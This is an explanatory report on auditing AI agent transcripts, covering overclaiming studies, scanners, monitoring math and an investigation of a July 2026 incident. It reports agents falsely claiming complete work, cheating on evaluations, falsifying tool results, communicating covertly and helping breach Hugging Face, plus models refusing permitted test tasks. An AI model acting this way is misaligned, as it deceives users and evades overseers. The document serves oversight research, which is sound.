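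An agent that misunderstood its task will report the wrong work as a success, and an agent that has lost part of its context can only repeat what its last summary contained. Training may also reward reports that make incomplete work look finished.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured how often agents overclaim. They gave agents built on 12 models sets of files to review, with tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context window. The researchers did not pressure the agents to lie, and they asked them in the prompt to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output.

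Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. This means 55% of all runs ended with a misleading report. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned its coverage, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made that false claim in 10% of its incomplete runs and didn't disclose the gap in 66%.

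Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The extra misses came from skipping files, but the false claim takes away the user's reason to check those files.

Using subagents doesn't solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate, coverage improved, but a large majority of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. The main agent may also have no record of a subagent's work except the subagent's own report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

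False claims are also common in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the one that tested the ledger, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports, and two or more in 23%. The 37% is a different measure from the 55%, because it includes any such claim about the work, however small, and excludes gaps that the agent didn't mention.

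They also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, to find out what agents get wrong. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check applied to an older version. The tests and the health check were real, so a reviewer who confirmed them might well have trusted the rest of the report. The sample includes only mistakes that users caught, and those that nobody caught may look different.

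Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of the agent's time. That is little work while the user is still at the keyboard. It would be more work for the engineer if other teams had already built on the migrated code by the time she found the mistake.

A program can check a report's claims against the transcript. Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each claim and compare it with earlier records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. In one session, the agent had reported a list with infinite scrolling, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, which the model had missed when simply asked.

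This makes an agent's report much safer to use, but it doesn't reveal what the report leaves out. If the migration agent's report never mentions a database, the engineer won't learn that the tests ran on customer records, even if every claim in the report is true.

### How to test a summary

Readers can't easily tell what a fluent summary has left out, and AI analysts gave investigators of the July incident at Hugging Face some poor summaries. A company that relies on summaries should therefore measure how much information is lost in them.

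One way to test whether summaries keep what matters is to plant events in transcripts and count how many appear in the summaries. Smyth and colleagues show how to plant defects carefully in files. Before running any agent, they listed each defect with every file and line that a reader would need to identify it. They then confirmed that a model given only those files reported the defect, that the model stopped reporting it once the defect was removed, and that every listed file was necessary. Without such checks, an evaluator can't tell whether an event is missing because the summary failed or because the event was never recognisable.

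For a long run, the planted events should look as ordinary as the copied settings file, since a summariser will rarely omit a deleted database. Some should be pairs of events that occur far apart and matter only in combination. Checking the part summaries as well as the final report shows which level loses the detail. The test also needs enough events to give a precise estimate. If 45 of 50 appear in the final report, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

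Links from each statement to its source passage let a reviewer check whether the summary is accurate, and they may also help a monitor. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real coding sessions, each cut off before the user objected to something. Eight models had to identify the decision at issue and cite the evidence. The models worked either from the original record or from a version that a simple program had sorted by task, with the original text and position of each item intact.

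All eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often with the sorted version, by 3 to 12 percentage points. With only 100 sessions, the smaller gains could be due to chance. Even the best models succeeded in just 61% of sessions. Sun and colleagues broke down the results by input size for three models, which averaged 67% on the shortest third of the original records and 42% on the longest third. Sorting raised the average for the longest third by about 11 points. The average session had only 54,000 tokens, so it isn't clear how much sorting would help with sessions of millions of tokens.

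Readers can't find what a summary omits by following its links, because the links lead only to passages that the summariser chose. Anthropic's reviewers also read random samples, but these rarely include an event that happens only once. In the run of 5 million tokens, reading five random parts would take 13 hours, with a 5% chance of including the one that contains the event.

The most direct test is whether people reach the same verdict from the summary as from the full transcript. User studies often rely on participants' own ratings instead, which are easier to collect. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace that shows a research agent's run as a tree of the directions it pursued, postponed and ruled out, with links from each result to the decision behind it. Fourteen researchers reported that they understood the agent's decisions better, and with less effort, than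 with an ordinary chat window. But people can feel better informed and still miss the same errors.

These errors can be small. In interviews for the same project, one researcher described finding by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases when the design called for 2,000. Suh and colleagues argue that asking the agent follow-up questions only partly helps, because the researcher has to know what to ask about.

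Simple agreement between verdicts can also mislead. As an illustration, suppose reviewers with full transcripts find a serious problem in 2 of 100 runs, while reviewers with summaries clear all 100. They agree on 98% of the runs, yet the summaries have hidden every problem. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

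Here both are 0.98, so κ is 0, which means that the summaries were no help in telling bad runs from good ones.

It would be better to plant a problem in half of the runs, assign reviewers at random to read either the summary or the transcript, and compare how many problems each group finds and how many harmless runs it flags. The transcripts would have to be short enough for people to read in full. For a run of several days, the summary has to be judged against the planted problems instead. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind on runs of millions of tokens.

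## How are finished runs audited?

An audit comes too late to stop a run, but the auditor has the whole record and can choose what to look for. Audits usually cover many runs. A company might want to know, for example, how often its coding agents report that all tests passed when they didn't.

Dubois and colleagues set out a seven-step procedure for questions like this, based on practice at the UK's AI Security Institute, METR, RAND and elsewhere. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes lessons from searching the center's own evaluations for cheating.

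### From a question to a scanner

Suppose the company has 10,000 finished coding runs. The auditor starts by writing down the question she wants to answer and how the answer will be used, much as in Automated Information Triage. She also needs to know what the agents were told, which tools they had and what counted as success.

She then puts the transcripts into a database that she can filter by date, model or outcome. Dubois and colleagues dropped incomplete runs from their own example, but they say the choice depends on the purpose of the analysis. Dropping them here would be a mistake, because an agent may have reported success just before the program crashed. The auditor can also add information that the transcripts lack, for example by rerunning the tests on each run's final code and storing the result.

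The third step is to read some transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing passes and failures, runs of different lengths, runs that hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Reading these would show that a claim about tests can be wrong in several ways. In the migration excerpt, for example, the summary read "all tests pass" even though the run had skipped three of them.

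She can now replace the general question with signals that a program or a model can look for: a statement in the final report that the tests passed, the result of the last test command, and any edits after it. A scanner then applies the same search to every transcript. A simple text search can collect the test results, but finding the claim itself takes a language model, because agents word it in many ways. The model needs a rubric, such as this invented one:

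| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Supported | The full set of tests passed after the last edit |
| Overstated | The agent skipped, disabled or left out some tests |
| Outdated | The tests passed, but the agent edited the code afterwards |
| False | The last test run failed, or the agent never ran the tests |
| Other | The claim is wrong or doubtful in some other way |

The "other" label lets the scanner flag cases the auditor didn't anticipate. Dubois and colleagues also advise asking the scanner for an explanation before the label and for the passage that supports the label, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. The prompt has to make clear that the model's job is to grade, because some of their scanners continued the agent's task instead.

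Scanners, like monitors, are less reliable on long transcripts. Answering this question requires only the final report, the test results and the list of edits, so a program can extract those and give the model nothing else. It would be much harder to select the relevant parts of the transcript for a question about whether the agent ever exceeded its instructions.

### Checking the scanner against people

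Before using the results, the auditor compares the scanner's labels with labels from people who haven't seen the scanner's. The sample should include runs from every category and runs the scanner didn't flag, since its misses can only be found there. One careful person can answer an objective question, such as whether a test failed, but a question that takes more judgment, such as whether a report is misleading, needs several people.

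Dubois and colleagues tested a scanner for refusals in cybersecurity tasks on 400 labelled samples. For the simple question of whether the agent refused, it reached an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines precision, P, and recall, R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The scanner also chose the right one of four refusal categories 99.0% of the time. These scores are excellent, but a refusal is easier to recognise than a subtly false report, and one researcher supplied the labels. After reviewing the scanner's results, the team changed its definition of an indirect refusal and checked the scanner against the validation set again. An auditor who revises a scanner this way should set aside some labelled runs for a final test, because the runs already used for checking have influenced the rubric.

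Changing a scanner's model means validating the scanner again. There is no established rule for how many labels are enough. Dubois and colleagues list several other open questions, including how much results vary between repeated scans and whether looking for several behaviours at once makes a scanner worse.

Last, the company could use the results to correct the false reports or to compare how often different models make them. If it finds that one model's reports are often outdated, it could have the program around the agent rerun the tests after every final edit.

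### Inspect Scout, Docent and Insights Generator

Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built with Meridian Labs, automates much of this procedure. It runs scanners on thousands of transcripts in parallel and compares their results with human labels. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it includes scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools. It can also handle compaction, transcripts with several agents, and transcripts too long for the scanner's context window.

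By default, the function that prepares a transcript for a custom scanner leaves out system messages, according to Meridian Labs' documentation. These messages contain the agent's standing instructions, so an auditor checking whether the agent followed those instructions has to add the messages back.

Scout is most useful to someone who knows what to look for. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, helps people form questions by summarising, clustering and searching transcripts for human review. Dubois and colleagues cite its launch post for the discovery of the revealing file path in AgentHarm's error messages. Few people would have written a scanner for that path unless they already suspected it was there.

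*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI system that automates more of the search for patterns. A coordinating model sends "scouts" to read a sample of transcripts and propose hypotheses. "Investigators" then test each hypothesis on every transcript, for example by comparing successful runs with failed ones. The final report includes only confirmed findings, each with the share of runs affected and links to examples. In a representative finding, 94 of 112 failed runs that used Python produced no error message but applied the wrong mathematical model, so a search for error messages would have missed them.

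Manglik and colleagues gave reports from several systems to experts, who used them to improve the program around an agent. With Insights Generator's reports, the agent's score rose by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the best alternative. Insights Generator didn't cover noticeably more problems than its competitors, so its advantage seems to come from better evidence and explanations. However, Scale was testing its own product, and the test measured improvement in agents' performance, not success at catching misconduct.

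Any system that gets its hypotheses from a sample tends to miss rare events. If 10 of 10,000 runs contain a serious problem and the scouts read 100 at random, they have a 90% chance of missing all 10. To find such a problem, the auditor would probably have to name it in her question.

### How an audit changed the reading of test scores

The UK AI Security Institute's study of 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity challenges shows that a score can be very misleading without the transcripts behind it. The institute gave nine models from two developers ten attempts at each challenge. Such tests are usually scored by the share of challenges a model solves at least once. The newest model from each developer solved 55%, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

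The transcripts showed that one model, which the study calls B4, had often refused to attempt the task. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted this refusal as its answer, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its score therefore couldn't show what it was unable to do.

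Refusals lower a score more when they fall on the same challenges every time than when they are spread at random. Suppose a model that tries has a 20% chance of solving a challenge. Over ten attempts, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If it refuses a random 30% of attempts, that chance falls only to 78%. But if it refuses the same challenges every time, it scores zero on those, however capable it is. At least some of B4's refusals seem to have been consistent in this way, because it hardly used its main tools on seven of ten challenges that no model solved.

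Other models had less obvious problems. Three tended to give up partway through, writing long farewell messages or asking a user for help when there was no user. Two reasoning models barely used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to high. UK AISI didn't rerun the tests with these problems fixed, so nobody knows how many more challenges the models would have solved. Because of these problems, a low score no longer counted as evidence that a model was safe.

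In the study, scanning 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30, or 33p each. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 per statement. The scanner read only the agents' own commentary, one message at a time, which proved more reliable than giving it the whole transcript. Reading the tool results too would cost more. The researchers only spot-checked the scanner's answers and scanned only some of the transcripts, so the frequencies they report for particular statements are rough.

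### Counting runs that cheated

An audit can also change a measurement by showing that some successes weren't real. METR treats a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual setup. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating runs.

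| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. An agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It solves three, fails three without cheating, and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the auditor discards those runs. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore shorter than eight hours, longer than eight hours, or exactly eight hours, respectively.

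METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which seems right for a user who wants to know how often the agent will do the work as requested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by this measure. But the method may underestimate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat. Discarding the cheating runs instead left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

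All three estimates also depend on METR having found all the cheating, because any cheating run that the audit missed counts as a success and raises the estimate. METR adds that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and it doesn't consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

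METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was open enough for OpenAI's monitoring to catch. If a future model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean audit would not show whether the model had behaved well or hidden its misbehaviour.

### Finding the decisive error

Once an audit has identified a failed run, someone has to work out where it went wrong. Most failed runs contain several mistakes, and many of them don't matter. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest:

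t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t makes the run succeed

The Who&When test contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The labels depend on what would have happened after a correction, which a reader of the log has to imagine.

The best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. Reading the whole log at once worked better for identifying the agent, while going through it one step at a time usually worked better for finding the step. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the exact step fell to nearly zero. Most of these results used GPT-4o, which is now a very old model.

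*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, tests whether a model can find every error in a run and identify its type, such as an invented tool result or a departure from the goal. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for getting both the location and the type right.

Later scores are much higher, at least on familiar kinds of run. *RecordRoute* (2026) trained a model to locate errors, and the model found the exact step 82% of the time on sets of tasks it hadn't seen in training. But on runs from unfamiliar agent programs, its accuracy was 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always guessing the last step. When each of the eight programs counts equally, its accuracy is 55%, compared with 44% for an earlier method.

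That last-step guess shows that a method can score well on a test without analysing what happened in the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) treats the position of the labelled error as the main confounding factor in this research and reports scores as a gain over a guess based on position alone. It also cites work arguing that a single labelled step is often the wrong target because a failure may have several causes.

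Guessing that the root error is at the end of the run would work poorly for long runs. The sources in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) have median run lengths of 51 to about 258 steps, and the median distance from the root error to the end of the run ranges from 24 to 186 steps.

An auditor may only need to know roughly where a run went wrong. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) came within five steps of the critical error 72.8% of the time, so a person could often find the error by reading 11 steps instead of hundreds. Someone who wanted to intervene before the damage would need the guess to fall on the critical step or one of the three before it, which happened in 50.2% of cases. Asking the same model directly 40 times and taking the most common answer used slightly more tokens and did worse.

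Some models may also have more information about the error than their answers show. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models that had read a failed run. On one dataset, the classifier for Qwen 7B found the failing step in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for the best prompt.

These methods start from a run known to have failed, but runs can also contain errors without obviously failing. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found at least one error in 67.7% of 2,790 transcripts of research agents. An auditor who asks a model to find "the error" in every run will therefore get many answers, most of them probably unimportant.

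### Human review of flagged runs

AI companies audit their own agents partly through offline monitoring, in which a model reads transcripts after the agents have acted and flags any that look suspicious. People then examine the flagged transcripts, decide whether they are worrying and choose a response. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examined what companies publish about how well this works and identified only two that had published anything, Anthropic and OpenAI.

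Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts but not how many reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it. OpenAI says its monitor caught everything employees had reported, but that is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

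The stages multiply. If c is the share of runs that the company monitors, m the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, f the share of those that survive later filters, and h the share that reviewers recognise and escalate, then the company catches

c × m × f × h

of its harmful runs. As an illustration, 95% coverage, 90% flagged, 80% surviving the filters and 90% escalated gives 62%. A company that published only the second number would appear to catch 90%.

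GovAI recommends that companies report the share of model output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. The synthetic attacks also have to resemble real ones, or the other figures don't mean much. This may be the hardest recommendation to follow, because nobody has a large collection of real attacks for comparison.

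Reviewers' decisions should be tested separately. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's approval experiment let a dangerous command through. Someone reading a flagged transcript has more time and a reason to be suspicious, so h should be much higher, but neither company seems to have published its value.

### When bad runs are rare

Suppose 10 of the company's 10,000 runs contain serious misconduct, and the company checks all 10,000 with a scanner that has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

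| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 208 | 9,792 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 208 flagged runs are bad, so the scanner's precision is just under 4%. If p is the share of runs that are bad, r the recall and q the false positive rate, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)q)

Reviewing the flagged runs at 20 minutes each takes 69 hours, which is tedious but possible, and far less work than reading 10,000 transcripts. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.08%.

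A scanner can have this problem even if its validation score is high. Suppose a scanner has 99.8% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate. On a sample in which half the runs are bad, its F1 is 0.998, the same as the refusal scanner's. It would flag the 10 bad runs among the company's 10,000, but also 20 harmless ones, so only a third of its flags would be right.

The number of flags is also a poor guide to how common misconduct is. An auditor can in principle correct for the scanner's errors, where F is the share of runs it flags:

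estimated share of bad runs = (F − q) / (r − q)

With F at 2.08%, this gives the correct answer of 0.1%. But if the true false positive rate were 1.9% instead of 2%, the same number of flags would imply 0.23%, and at 2.1% the estimate would be negative. Testing the scanner on 400 harmless runs could narrow its false positive rate only to between about 1% and 4%. When problems are rare, someone has to read the flagged runs before the company can estimate how common the problems are.

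Recall is even harder to measure, because a random validation sample of 400 would probably contain no bad runs. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic cases, or running a broader scanner first and having people label what it finds. The broader scanner also misses some kinds of misconduct, so the second method measures recall only for the kinds it can detect.

### Which runs should people read?

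Instead of using the scanner, the company could have people read a sample of runs. It can draw a random sample without predicting what might go wrong. A risk-based sample focuses on runs that could do the most damage, such as those with access to customer data. The table's illustrative figures assume that 1,000 of the runs are high-risk, that these include 6 of the 10 bad runs, and that reviewers recognise every bad run they read.

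| Method | Runs that people read | Bad runs found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all runs | 208 | 0.2 |
| Random sample of high-risk runs | 208 | 1.2 |
| Scan of high-risk runs only | 25 | 4.8 |
| Scan of all runs | 208 | 8 |

Scanning every run finds the most bad runs. Scanning only the high-risk runs finds more than half as many with about an eighth of the reading, but it misses all four bad runs outside that group. At the AI Security Institute's cost of 33p per transcript, scanning all 10,000 runs would cost about £3,300 per question, and probably much more if the runs lasted all night.

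Random sampling does badly here only because the problem is so rare. If 5% of the runs falsely claimed that their tests had passed, a random sample of 208 would contain about ten of them, and auditors could estimate the rate at roughly 3% to 9%. They might also find problems that nobody had written a scanner for. But finding nothing in the sample would be weak evidence against rare misconduct, because as many as 140 of the 10,000 runs could still be bad at 95% confidence.

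A company that scans every run should therefore still have people read some of the unflagged ones, chosen partly at random and partly by risk. This would show whether the scanner was missing something common, but it wouldn't reliably find rare misses. Reading 300 of the 9,792 unflagged runs at random would give only a 6% chance of finding at least one of the two bad ones.

Bad runs from the two kinds of sample need different weights when they are combined. If reviewers read 150 of 1,000 high-risk runs and 58 of 9,000 others, each bad run in the first group stands for about 7 runs and each in the second for about 155. An auditor who pooled the samples without weighting them would overestimate the overall rate of misconduct if it was concentrated in the high-risk group. Weighting corrects this, but a single bad run among the 58 then adds about 155 to the estimated total, so the company would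 want to read more ordinary runs before acting on it.

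## What did investigators learn from reconstructing runs that lasted days?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages without permission. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their methods as well as their findings, so it is also a rare test of whether anyone can reconstruct long runs from their transcripts.

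### What the investigators had to read

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. They also had about 1.2 million entries from the message board. This count overstates the board's activity because the agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of fragments. After grouping the fragments, the investigators counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

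OpenAI kept the exact lengths of the transcripts confidential. If they averaged 5 million tokens, for example, they would total 6.5 billion, and one person reading full-time would need about 160 years to read them. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits.

They therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, often with several layers of subagents. OpenAI provided free model credits, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also raised their speed limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. In the illustration, running all twelve of the investigators' main scanners would take about 33 hours at the lower limit and just over three hours at the higher one. The limit largely determines how many questions they can ask on a two-day visit.

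These analysis agents spared the investigators from reading billions of tokens, but they wrote well over 1,000 pages of their own. At 400 words a page, 1,000 pages would take about 28 hours to read, and the writing was often hard to follow and buried the main findings. For three of the twelve scanners, including those for joint projects and team structures, the investigators didn't have time to take in much of the final analysis.

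The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, leaving out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

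### Rebuilding the timeline

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators couldn't compare what different agents were doing at the same moment or tell which of two agents had an idea first.

Some actions had revealed the time, for example when an agent ran a command that printed the date. The investigators used these as fixed points and spread the other actions evenly between them. If the actions at positions n₁ and n₂ in a transcript happened at times t₁ and t₂, the estimated time of the action at position n is

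t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

If action 400 happened at 2:00 and action 500 at 2:50, the formula puts action 430 at 2:15. But if action 401 was a test that took 40 minutes, action 430 happened at about 2:43.

To check the method, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from the known times around it. Over about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so the checks mostly covered places with many other known times nearby. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

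The reconstructed timeline is accurate enough to show that message traffic peaked on 11 July, but not always to show who did something first. One event seemed to have happened before the message board existed. The investigators suspect a misordered transcript, a bad estimate or a mistake in classifying the event.

OpenAI told the investigators that recovering the original times of the tool calls wasn't feasible with the time and computing power available. Logging each call's time as it happened would have avoided the problem with almost no overhead.

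### How much was missing?

The investigators also had to check whether they had the right transcripts, which they could do because the message board was a second record of the same events. They picked 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one.

It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript had ended early or a machine reset had wiped part of it. It couldn't trace the last one. (The report's breakdown of the six lists seven cases, so one of the counts must be wrong.)

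Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. The 95% claim is slightly optimistic, because a sample result of 99 out of 100 is consistent with a true share just under 95%. The sample supports the 90% claim, since 93 out of 100 is consistent with a true share of roughly 86% to 97%.

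The check could also miss agents that joined the attack without using the board. Most of the transcripts came from a search for mentions of the board, so these agents could be missing from both records. The investigators found agents communicating elsewhere, but their scans suggest that this was a small minority of the traffic.

The same check had given a much worse result on the second visit. The investigators then had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six of the 15. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

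The set of transcripts OpenAI had picked as relevant therefore left out most of what had happened. The investigators had asked for broader data before that visit, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because assembling more would take a lot of time. After the test showed how much was missing, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts by including every run of the two models on this test between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's location.

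### Conclusions that changed

Each visit produced a substantially different report.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could work out |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about rules, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who gave work to whom, and the order of events in the large joint projects |

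The investigators at first thought that a word that kept appearing on the board was the name of a project phase. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool results, which an earlier deception scanner had missed.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis throughout, so a better model can't explain these changes. The investigators did have more complete records, more time, a higher speed limit and somewhat better prompts. If OpenAI hadn't invited them back a third time, the published account would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

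### What the analysis agents got wrong

Wijk and colleagues write that their analysis agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators had an agent search all the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims didn't hold up. The investigators also think a person with enough time would have written reports whose stated confidence better matched the evidence.

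The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look routine. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. A second opinion from the same model may therefore repeat the bias or make it worse.

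The investigators couldn't rule out that the analysis agents lied to them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and those had knowingly joined in out-of-bounds activity. Reading about agents that helped one another might also have made an analysis agent more inclined to do the same. The investigators didn't catch an analysis agent lying but aren't confident they would have. They could have compared the agents' work with that of a competitor's model, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read unredacted chains of thought from OpenAI's models.

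These weaknesses matter less for some findings than for others. One scanner looked for agents that considered warning a human about what was happening. It flagged ten cases, of which only three to six were real, and none of the agents in those cases warned anyone. People can check ten passages by hand, so this result is fairly reliable unless the scanner missed many cases. The investigators are less sure how impressive the agents' coordination was, because judging it meant interpreting thousands of messages that made little sense out of context. They warn that their analysis agents may have exaggerated it.

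### Is AI help keeping up?

Greenblatt argues that incidents are getting harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at helping people understand them. According to the report he co-wrote, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. These claims are compatible because investigators can depend on AI even if it isn't improving fast enough to keep up with the incidents.

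The July incident gives some support to his pessimism. The agents read and acted on one another's messages, so the investigators often couldn't understand one run without following several others. The best help available to them made mistakes a careful person wouldn't have made and produced more analysis than they could read. A more capable group of agents could presumably leave a record that is even harder to follow.

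But one incident can't establish a trend, and several of the worst difficulties had little to do with how capable the agents were. The missing timestamps and incomplete selection of transcripts came from how OpenAI stored and searched its records, and the six-day limit came from the arrangements for the visits. OpenAI could improve all of these without a better model.

To test the claim, researchers would have to give successive generations of models the same job, such as finding planted events in the records of ever larger groups of agents, and check whether accuracy rises or falls. There doesn't seem to be a published test like this. Until there is, Greenblatt's claim is a reasonable worry from someone who has done this kind of work, and a good reason to keep records that are easier to reconstruct.

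### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day, 26 August. It covers what the outside investigation left out, including the signs OpenAI's staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
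| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After a shared service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, made fixes and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

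OpenAI's monitoring produced alerts in time, but the people responding to them treated each one as a separate technical fault. A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss connections in the same way. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July it didn't yet understand the wider implications of the message board. Fortune highlighted its admission that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

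Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. As with the 100 sampled messages, investigators needed a second organisation's records to settle the question.

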